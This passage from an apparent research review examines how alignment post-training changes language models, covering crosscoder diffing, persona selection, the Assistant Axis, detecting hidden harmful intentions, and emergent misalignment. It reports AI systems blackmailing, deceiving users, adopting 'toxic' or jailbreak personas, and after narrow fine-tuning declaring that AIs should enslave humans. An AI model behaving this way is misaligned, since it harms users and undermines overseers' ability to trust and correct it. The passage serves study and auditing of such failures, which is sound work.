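Newer methods also rely on assumptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes training an autoencoder on the base model and then adapting it in stages to the fine-tuned model and its data, which helps to separate the effect of the new model from that of the new text. This assumes that each latent keeps its meaning as the autoencoder adapts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a model describe the differences in words, so it doesn't need a fixed list of latents. The paper argues for diffing because problem behaviours typically enter during fine-tuning and so show up in the difference between the models. But Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's blackmail largely to expectations from pretraining that safety training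 had not changed. Diffing would miss any behaviour, even a dangerous one, that post-training failed to change.

Crosscoders have a more specific bias toward latents that both models share. A shared latent takes up one place in the dictionary but reduces the reconstruction error for both models, so a latent that serves only one model has to reduce that model's error by an unusually large amount to be included. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) demonstrated the effect in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, using artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Every version of the crosscoder learned those exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

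The remedy was to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. This recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but also raised the number of false alarms, including shared concepts wrongly labelled exclusive. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen assistants, the method found a Llama latent for American exceptionalism and several Qwen latents for pro-China narratives, while an ordinary crosscoder found only one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Even a latent classified as shared may not mean the same thing in both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models of different designs and found some latents with similar lengths in both but exactly opposite directions.

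A crosscoder can therefore overstate or understate what alignment changed. The old penalty made shared concepts look new, while the limited dictionary makes new concepts hard to find. Minder and colleagues fixed the first problem, so a repaired crosscoder is, if anything, biased towards the small-edit view.

The way researchers select latents also biases the comparison, because it makes concepts learned from human writing much more likely to be kept. Researchers name a latent by reading the texts that activate it, and tend to set aside those they can't make sense of. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, kept only interpretable latents with a clear effect on behaviour before scoring how exclusive they were. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it would also discard a strategy that reinforcement learning had produced and no human author had ever described.

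If a comparison finds a mechanism from the base model at work in the aligned model, that is good evidence that post-training reused it. Failing to find a new mechanism is weak evidence that there is none, unless the method has found new ones before. An auditor can test the method by training in a change that the base model can't have had and looking for it. The auditor should mix the data for that change into plenty of ordinary post-training data, because a narrow fine-tune would make the change too easy to find.

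## Testing whether the assistant is a character the base model already had

An assistant can reuse many of the base model's mechanisms and still have a character that the base model never had. On one influential account, though, the character also comes from the base model. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate a huge number of characters, and post-training selects one and refines it. If this is right, an auditor can predict much of what an assistant will do in a new situation by asking what that character would do.

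### The persona selection model

The idea goes back at least to 2022, when the pseudonymous writer janus described base models as simulators, able to produce many characters without being any of them. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as playing a role, and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) discussed how little detail developers had first given the assistant character. Marks and colleagues, who do not claim to have originated the idea, named it the persona selection model in February 2026, stated it precisely and collected the evidence for it.

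Marks and colleagues describe pretraining as giving a model a probability distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the "Assistant" in a chat transcript. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, raising the probability of versions that would have given the example response and lowering the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the text of the conversation affect which version appears. The traits of this character strongly influence how the finished assistant behaves.

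Suppose a base model assigns some probability to each of three versions of the Assistant, and every training example shows the Assistant correcting a user's mistake.

| Version of the Assistant | Chance of correcting a mistake | Probability before training | After one example | After five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite expert | 90% | 30% | 56% | 73% |
| Flatterer | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.002% |
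| Rude expert | 80% | 20% | 33% | 27% |

Five examples are enough to make the flatterer very unlikely. But the rude expert becomes more likely than before, because the examples provide evidence about honesty and almost none about manners. On this account, a developer has to consider everything a response implies about the character who would give it. The same reasoning would explain emergent misalignment, since bad behaviour in one narrow area is evidence of a bad character.

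Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that the Assistant's character may not explain everything the system does. Post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax Claude uses to call tools, which no character in the pretraining data knew. The Assistant may also differ between contexts. For example, a prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can outweigh the evidence from training. The model also sometimes drops the character or plays it badly.

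These allowances are reasonable, but they make the persona selection model hard to refute. When an assistant insists that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the mistake to the network's limited ability to portray a competent character. They may well be right, but the same explanation could cover almost any behaviour that no human character would show. Many of the supporting results were also known before Marks and colleagues stated the model, so predictions that researchers have tested since then are more informative.

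#### How it differs from conditioning

The persona selection model is a weaker claim than the view that fine-tuning is conditioning. On the conditioning view, the whole network is still a text predictor after post-training, which has changed only its estimate of the hidden facts behind a text, such as who is writing and why. The persona selection model requires only that the Assistant is a simulated character, so post-training may have changed other parts of the network as well.

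Marks and colleagues doubt strict conditioning for two reasons. A few internal features seem specific to post-trained models, although these made up less than 1% of features in the crosscoder study by Minder and colleagues. Post-trained models also sometimes show the Assistant's preferences in text the Assistant isn't writing, where a pure predictor should have no preferences.

### Persona vectors

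If post-training selects among existing characters, the base model should already represent their traits, and training should move the model along those representations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find these representations. Lambert notes that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Prompts based on the description elicit some responses that show the trait and others that show its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of responses. Adding it to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

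Marks and colleagues draw on this work for one of their main arguments. System prompts, examples within a conversation and training data all moved models along the same vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy. If a prompt changes a character by supplying evidence about it, training that moves the same representation may do so too. The vector for evil could also be broken down into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text that contains those things. This overlap is only suggestive, because a network that wrote cruel text for some other reason might still activate its representation of cruelty.

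Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for persona vectors at 17 points during the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers had the model continue stories about a character called Alex. In one example, Alex intends to cause harm and has just found a neighbour's wallet. They kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from these early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B.

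The study also compared stages of post-training. Imitation training mainly made the model harder to steer towards rudeness. DPO accounted for most of the suppression of evil and sycophancy, and the later reinforcement learning added little. The researchers conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them.

This conclusion goes further than the steering results, which show only that the assistant kept the base model's concept of evil. A network needs that concept to understand stories and news reports, whatever its own character, so an assistant with an entirely new character would probably have kept it too. The same limitation applies to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), which reports that probes for emotion worked as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones and counts this as support for the persona selection model.

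### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined where the assistant falls among the characters a model can play. They used the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role. The researchers discarded responses that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each character.

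They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical or theatrical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. The order of the roles along it was very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. With no role to play, each model's distance from the professional end was within 3% of the full range. Along the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

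Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average when playing other characters. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, normally gave its real name, but after steering it introduced itself as a developer named Alex Carter. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. In Qwen and Llama, keeping activations at or above a set minimum on the axis cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four ability benchmarks.

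#### The axis in base models

To find out whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end led to completions with more therapists and consultants, more friendly and helpful traits, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and acquired other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

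This experiment is better evidence of inheritance than the early persona vectors, because it concerns the direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. But the researchers derived that axis from the assistants, so the experiment doesn't show that the axis was important in the base models. In a separate check, the Gemma base model had nearly the same principal components as the assistant, but the researchers had given it role-play text written by the assistant, so some of the similarity may come from the text.

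The axis is also far from a full description of a character. Consultants differ in honesty, so an assistant's resemblance to one doesn't show what it would do when honesty has bad consequences. On ordinary chat responses, all the persona components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

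#### Drifting away from the assistant

Post-training seems to hold the model near the assistant end only loosely. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In a separate test, models that had moved further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

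A persona's distance from the assistant doesn't determine its risk on its own. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful responses. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical study, describes the assistant as a privileged persona among many that remain after post-training. On this view, the base model is most useful to an auditor for identifying what the assistant might turn into when a conversation pulls it out of character.

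### Predicting behaviour from the base model

Another test is whether the base model's predictions about a character match how the post-trained model plays it. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave Olmo 3 7B Instruct a hidden prompt. According to the prompt, the model secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier gives too much change. Amram filtered out answers that were harmful or looked unusual.

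The base model then scored each remaining answer $x$ under two descriptions of the assistant, one that mentioned the secret wish and a neutral one:

$$\Lambda(x)=\ln P_{\text{base}}(x\mid\text{secret wish})-\ln P_{\text{base}}(x\mid\text{neutral})$$

A positive value means the base model assigns the answer a higher probability when it comes from an assistant with the secret wish. One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the values for 30 answers. Amram reports the result as an AUC, the probability that a set of answers from the secretly harmful model scores higher than a set from the ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The base model reached 0.94. When asked directly which prompt had produced each answer, the post-trained model reached only 0.36 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.48.

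The base model might have been detecting only the instruction to act helpful, harmless and honest. To check, Amram compared the secretly harmful model with one that had the same instruction but a hidden goal of becoming the user's closest friend. The method still distinguished the two, with an AUC of 0.88, but it couldn't when the models wrote lists of numbers instead of answers.

These results suggest that the base model had already learned subtle links between a character's motives and its wording in pretraining, and that the post-trained model still follows them. They don't show where the default Assistant came from, because all the hidden characters came from prompts. The Qwen family's base model also detected the Olmo model's secret harm nearly as well as Olmo's own base model did, so the links seem common to models trained on human text. This helps auditors who can't get the original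 base model, but it weakens the evidence for a special relationship between an assistant and its own base.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) examined how giving a model a persona changes its answers, before and after further training. The effects generally kept their direction, but training strengthened some much more than others. Training could also make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to one attribute. The earlier checkpoint therefore predicts the direction of a persona's effect better than its size.

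Tests of a base model can also miss a difference that becomes important later. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers added material about a desired character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model chose the answer that fitted the intended values 52.1% of the time, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap small enough to be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after fine-tuning that connected the values to the assistant. An auditor who tested only the two base models would have wrongly concluded that the pretraining material had no effect.

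### Preferences outside the assistant's turn

If the Assistant is one character among many, its preferences should affect what the Assistant writes but not the model's predictions about other people. The coin-flip experiment tests this by having a coin decide the Assistant's next task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a much higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task, even though it was predicting the user's words, but its base model did not show this bias.

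In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and varied both the order of the tasks and which side of the coin led to each. The base models stayed close to 50%. Most of the post-trained models favoured the harmless task, and the preference generally grew with model size. It was slight in Llama 3.1 8B, at about 54%, and strong in Qwen 2.5 14B, at about 83%. Gemma 3 4B slightly favoured the harmful task, for unknown reasons.

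#### When the preference appears

The checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B show where in training the preference arose. The base model gave the harmless outcome about 55%, and imitation training changed this little. DPO raised it to about 70%. Later reinforcement learning raised it again in a version of the test that used the chat format, but had no further effect in another version. The parallel Think model, trained to write out its reasoning, went through the same stages in the same order without acquiring the preference. Its DPO data compared reasoning quality, while the other model's data compared chat responses. Preference training on how an assistant should behave therefore seems to be responsible, though the two models also differed in other ways.

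Nguyen also read out the prediction at each layer. Inside the base model, the preference for the harmless outcome rose to about 66% before the last layers reduced it to 55%. Imitation training removed most of this internal preference, and DPO then produced a stronger one that reached the output. An auditor who looked only at outputs would think that the base model had almost no preference and that imitation training had done almost nothing. These results make it harder to call the preference after DPO simply new or inherited.

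The preference on the user's turn seems to come from the assistant's own preferences, not merely from post-training teaching the model what users usually want. Imitation training also exposed the model to many ordinary requests, but the preference appeared only with DPO. The harmful tasks that the assistants most disliked also tended to produce the strongest preference on the user's turn, with a pooled correlation of 0.62. Nguyen also argues that safety data contains an unusual number of harmful requests, which should make the model expect more of them. This argument is weaker, because safety examples are often a small share of post-training data and most of the other requests are harmless. But Nguyen didn't describe an assistant's character to the base models, so it's still unclear whether a prompt could produce the same effect.

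#### Text with no dialogue at all

Marks and colleagues report another case in which the assistant's values show up outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on how to make anthrax, with no user or assistant in it. The model always changed the subject instead of continuing the instructions. A pure predictor of documents would presumably have continued them at least occasionally.

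But most text that a chat model writes outside a dialogue still looks like the output of a base model. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it produced the end of a programming notebook, as if the request were a line in a file. This can happen even within a chat. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the placeholder "{prompt}", it responded with a long stretch of Python code.

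Marks and colleagues take these continuations as evidence against a strong hidden agent, since the model shows no coherent goals once the dialogue is gone. The evidence is limited because a request for a poem gives an agent little reason to pursue its goals. The continuations and the coin flips suggest that post-training left most of the text predictor alone but changed its predictions where the Assistant has strong preferences. An auditor who tests only neutral text outside the chat format could easily miss these changes.

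Post-trained models also differ from pure predictors in how they treat their own writing. In pretraining, a model can't influence the text it learns from, so it has no reason to recognise its own output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that post-trained models recognise theirs, at least implicitly, and predict much more confidently when the preceding text is their own. The paper interprets this as a shift from simulating a character to acting as one. Nguyen notes that in OLMo models this recognition first spread beyond the assistant's turns at the DPO stage, when the coin-flip preference also appeared.

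### What might lie beyond the character

How useful the base model is as a guide depends partly on whether anything besides the Assistant's character drives behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities without settling on one. The right-hand column lists what each would imply for an auditor.

| View | Source of the assistant's goals | What an auditor can learn from the base model |
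|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters that the network simulates | Which traits and characters the assistant could show |
| Router | Characters, plus a simple learned rule for choosing between them | How each character behaves, but not when it will appear |
| Actor or author | A second character playing the Assistant, or a story in which the Assistant appears | What kinds of actor or plot to look for |
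| Masked shoggoth | The network itself, which only pretends to be the Assistant | Little about goals that formed in post-training |

On the operating-system view, the network runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program and has no goals of its own. A relaxed version allows post-training to add simple parts, such as a filter for sexual content, as long as they have no goals either. The shoggoth view takes its name from an internet meme of a fictional monster wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals, which may be unlike those of any human character, and it could stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation.

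The router view poses the most difficulty for an auditor who relies on the base model's concepts. Suppose a model learns in pretraining to play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Post-training then rewards the assistant for being well informed but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user is deceived in both cases, but a search for the base model's representation of lying would probably find nothing in the second, because Bob really doesn't know about the Olympics and the rule for switching to him came from post-training.

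The coin-flip results fit several of these views. The Assistant's traits may leak into the other characters, as the operating-system view allows. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may now predict stories in which events tend to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Nguyen proposes training models to have clearly different characters and checking whether the preference on the user's turn follows the character. Nguyen also cites janus, who in 2025 described Claude 3 Opus as a policy in its own right, with no separate simulator underneath. If that description is accurate, it would be a mistake to look for a boundary between character and predictor in such a model.

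#### Looking for a single agent behind the characters

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character a model is playing. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a score for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. They trained the probe only on data from the default assistant.

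The probe also worked for other characters. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, the character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. The probe's predictions from the evil character's activations had a modest correlation of +0.24 with that character's own preferences. This correlation would be expected to be negative if the probe had only learned what the assistant likes. Adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other changed the choices of all six prompted characters, raising the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to 95%.

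The characters therefore seem to share some machinery for representing which option is better, but each applies its own standards. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underlying the characters, which one might expect if a single agent were playing every part. This is some evidence against the shoggoth view, but a probe trained on ordinary choices between tasks could miss an agent that rarely affects those choices.

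The result also shows that monitoring a model with one internal direction is risky. The direction that marked benign tasks as better for the assistant marked harmful tasks as better for the evil character. An auditor who had checked the probe only on the default assistant could completely misread it once the model left that role.

*Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an analysis of common training methods, explains why it matters whether the goals belong to the character or to the network. If they all belong to the character, a developer who gets the character right has solved most of the problem. If the network has goals of its own, preference training may improve only the character and leave those goals unchanged. In either case, preference training might not produce a coherent character, because raters usually judge one response at a time and may reward agreeable answers even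 if they would rather have an assistant that disagrees with them.

### Whether heavier reinforcement learning will weaken the model

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to reuse existing characters. First, developers may be adding little that is fundamentally new, as the elicitation theory holds. Second, reuse is an easy way to fit the training data, because most of it is conversations that a knowledgeable and decent person could plausibly have had. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of starting again in each species.

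Both reasons could weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. The elicitation theory may hold less well for longer training, and some future tasks may not resemble anything a person does. Marks and colleagues give the examples of running hundreds of factories at once and working directly with data from industrial sensors. They are confident that the persona selection model explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it will still do so after longer and more intensive post-training.

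*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the change is already visible. It claims that imitation training makes unwanted characters less likely without erasing them, while reinforcement learning does more than choose between characters. Its main evidence is that enough reward pressure can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read. Marks and colleagues say the persona selection model predicts readable reasoning only if the network treats that reasoning as the Assistant's thinking, and they don't know whether it does. So this evidence doesn't clearly contradict the persona selection model.

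Their reply to the general argument is that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and the persona selection model didn't seem to become a worse predictor. They present this as an impression, and they already found the model useful. The Olmo studies offer some support, since reinforcement learning generally changed persona steering and the coin-flip preference less than DPO did. But post-training was a small part of Olmo 3's training, so these results can't show what happens when reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as pretraining.

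Chatbot text in pretraining data complicates this question, as it did for refusals. A base model from 2026 may already contain the assistant's character because its pretraining data includes text from an earlier model that acquired the character in post-training. The persona selection model would then correctly describe the newer assistant, even if reinforcement learning had created the character in the earlier one.

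Reuse also doesn't guarantee that the base model will remain a good guide. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper both developed from the same ancestral limb, but nobody could have predicted flight from the ancestor alone. Rather than rely on impressions, researchers could write down what the Assistant's character implies for a set of unfamiliar situations before each new model is trained, then check whether these predictions become less accurate as the amount of reinforcement learning grows.

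## Training the aligned model further to see what changes

Another way to find out what alignment changed is to train the aligned model a little more and see how its behaviour changes. If alignment made only a small edit to the base model, a small amount of new training should undo it, and the model should return to the base model's behaviour. If alignment produced a new policy, the base model should be a poor predictor of how the model behaves after the new training.

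The new training data complicates the test because it also shapes the model's behavior. A model that writes insults after training on insults has only learned what the data contained. The test is informative when the data covers one narrow subject and the model changes far beyond it. Researchers found such a case by accident in 2025.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for simple Python code. The user appears to be a novice, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Evans, in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, describes what happened when the team then asked neutral questions that had nothing to do with code. The model often answered normally, but sometimes it said that AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for Nazis or gave dangerous advice. The team compared it with three other fine-tunes:

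| Further training | Misaligned answers to neutral questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw undisclosed | A substantial minority |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, with a reason | Almost none |
| Compliance with harmful requests (a jailbroken model) | Almost none |

The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training in the way a jailbroken model has.

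The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked its eight main questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on those questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Insecure code made only the two largest post-trained models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, significantly more misaligned both times. But insecure code seems to be a fairly weak trigger, since other teams have misaligned much smaller models by training them on bad medical, legal or financial advice.

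A single rate is also a poor guide to what kind of model the training produced. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models after training on 13 datasets, using 3,202 questions and tasks that covered eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. An auditor who wants to know whether a fine-tuned model has returned to its base model's behaviour therefore has to compare the two models on each behaviour.

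#### Models with little or no alignment to lose

Evans reports that emergent misalignment also occurs in base models, which never had alignment training. This suggests that it isn't only the removal of that training. The team fine-tuned base models on the insecure code and put the test questions in a format resembling the coding examples, because the models otherwise answered everything with code. In that format, the base models gave more misaligned answers than the instruction-tuned models did.

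Schreiber and Goldstein found a weaker effect in base models. They scored each model from 0 to 10 and subtracted the insecure copy's score from the secure copy's. The gap was 3.1 and 4.4 points in the two runs of the post-trained DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.3 and 2.3 points in its base model. Of the base model's two gaps, only the larger was statistically significant. This smaller change is compatible with base models giving more misaligned answers in total, if they were less aligned to begin with.

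OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a related test on a version of GPT-4o that had been post-trained but never taught to refuse harmful requests. Before further training, this version had a misalignment score of 7% because of a few specific problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the same training made ordinary GPT-4o. When the reasoning model o3-mini was trained with reinforcement learning, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. Safety training may therefore offer some protection during reinforcement learning, but losing it isn't what causes the broad misalignment.

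### How a small change becomes a large one

The change to the weights can be tiny. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, which alters a single weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two vectors:

$$W'x=Wx+b\,(a\cdot x)$$

For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, the adapter changes all 25 million entries but takes only 10,000 numbers to specify. It measures how far the input $x$ points along the direction $a$, then adds that much of $b$ to the output. If most conversations have some component along $a$, the model adds $b$ in almost all of them, and if $b$ makes answers more malicious, it will do so on every subject. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor guide to the size of the behavioural change.

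Broad misalignment can also appear when only a modest share of the data is bad. When OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect health advice, it appeared once a quarter of the examples were incorrect, though insecure code had to make up three quarters of the data. Reinforcement learning supplies less information than training on example answers, but rewarding bad advice also misaligned o3-mini. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

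Internal comparisons can miss such a change, for the reasons that led Kassem and colleagues to build a crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes. Broad behavioural measures can miss it too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour during this kind of fine-tuning, so an auditor who averaged over all behaviour would mostly be measuring changes in style.

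### Amplified characters from pretraining

Evans's explanation of the effect is similar to the persona selection model's. A malicious assistant is more likely than an aligned one to write insecure code for a novice, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious.

OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's pretraining data, then used 44 test questions to compare how active each latent was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment. The strongest effect came from a latent they called the toxic persona, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made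 misaligned versions behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Several of the other latents concerned sarcasm and joke advice. The toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts, while a sarcasm latent led to more factual errors. No misaligned model's behaviour matched the effect of any one latent, so training seems to have drawn on a mixture of characters. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini's written reasoning occasionally referred to its character as a "bad boy persona" or as DAN, a character that people use in jailbreaks.

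Fine-tuning also weakened the normal assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the latents that had become less active. The latent whose activity fell most responds to explanatory and instructional web pages, and in chats it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's message. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. But many of the latents that best restored alignment did little to misalign the original model when weakened. Losing the assistant's usual character therefore seems to remove a protection, while the misaligned characters produce the bad behaviour.

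#### What steering a single feature can show

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The researchers then selected about 30 promising features in each model and strengthened them one at a time. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature for a harmful jailbreak persona raised the rate to 62%, above the 35% that fine-tuning had reached. About a fifth of the selected features could cause misalignment, while features chosen at random almost never did.

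This is strong evidence that the models could behave badly in this way before the harmful fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works by amplifying these particular features. The features whose activity had risen most did not reliably have the strongest effect. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the best single feature reached 16%, while fine-tuning reached 25%. Vetter and colleagues also steered finished assistants, so some of the features may have formed during post-training. The jailbreak persona, for example, activates on text in which people ask an assistant to become "uncensored" or "evil", and such text hardly existed before chatbots.

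The researchers ran a million web documents through the models to find out where the features might have come from. The documents that activated the features most included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The researchers did not have the models' real pretraining data, so the results show only what sort of text the features respond to.

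Training on those documents did not reliably reproduce the effect. After a model cleaned up the human-written text and paired it with suitable questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent almost a third of the time. Gemma 3 reached 10.4% and mostly remained coherent when trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes. It reached only 4.0% when the answers were based on randomly chosen documents. The themes therefore mattered, but so did either the question-and-answer form or the model-written style. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one, and that the synthetic examples may be an efficient way to direct the model to that character.

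Other evidence suggests that the question-and-answer form matters more than the model-written style. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. Training on downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so human writing can cause it when it answers a question. But the most popular answers also caused some misalignment, so part of the effect may come from replacing the assistant's usual style with that of internet users, whatever the quality of their answers.

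### A weaker ability to tell characters apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They tested this in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, comparing each original assistant with copies trained on either secure or insecure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a guide to Himalayan plants, and rated each of 30 moral statements ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

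Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, the copy trained on secure code in 48%, and the copy trained on insecure code in 73%. Answers also became less consistent when the same character was asked the same question again. A measure of this consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning of any kind. A loss of general ability doesn't explain the difference, because none of the models trained on insecure code became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test.

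The researchers then looked inside Qwen3-235B. They prompted it with 1,000 characters, recorded its activations, and counted how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupied. Their measure is the participation ratio,

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If the characters differ equally along two directions, the ratio is 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, it is $100/82$, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged, so a fall indicates that the characters have become less varied.

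At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure copy than in the original model, and the fall was about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure copy. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two copies differed by only half a percentage point. Each copy came from a single training run, and both had lost about half their coherence on open-ended questions. The Qwen3-235B results therefore give weak support to the idea of collapse.

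The questionnaire results challenge the amplification account more directly. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness. The insecure models, answering without a role, mostly gave high ratings to everything. They did not answer like the toxic characters the researchers tested, though they might resemble some other character. Costa and Vicente think amplification and collapse can happen together.

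#### What each account implies about the base model

If fine-tuning amplifies characters already in the base model, that model is a useful guide to what could go wrong. An auditor could look for villains and cynics in it, learn how they behave, and watch for signs of them in the assistant. Amplification would also explain why training on one subject affects behavior on others, since a character's traits appear together in human writing.

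Under collapse, comparison with the base model shows what the fine-tuned model lost but doesn't predict how it will behave. A model that no longer separates helpfulness from malice may mix answers in ways that no character in the pretraining text would, so watching for known villains would catch only some of the failures. Costa and Vicente propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original answers when playing other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, amplification would be enough to cause the effect.

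OpenAI's method can't settle the dispute by itself, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining data describes every change in terms of concepts from pretraining.

### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

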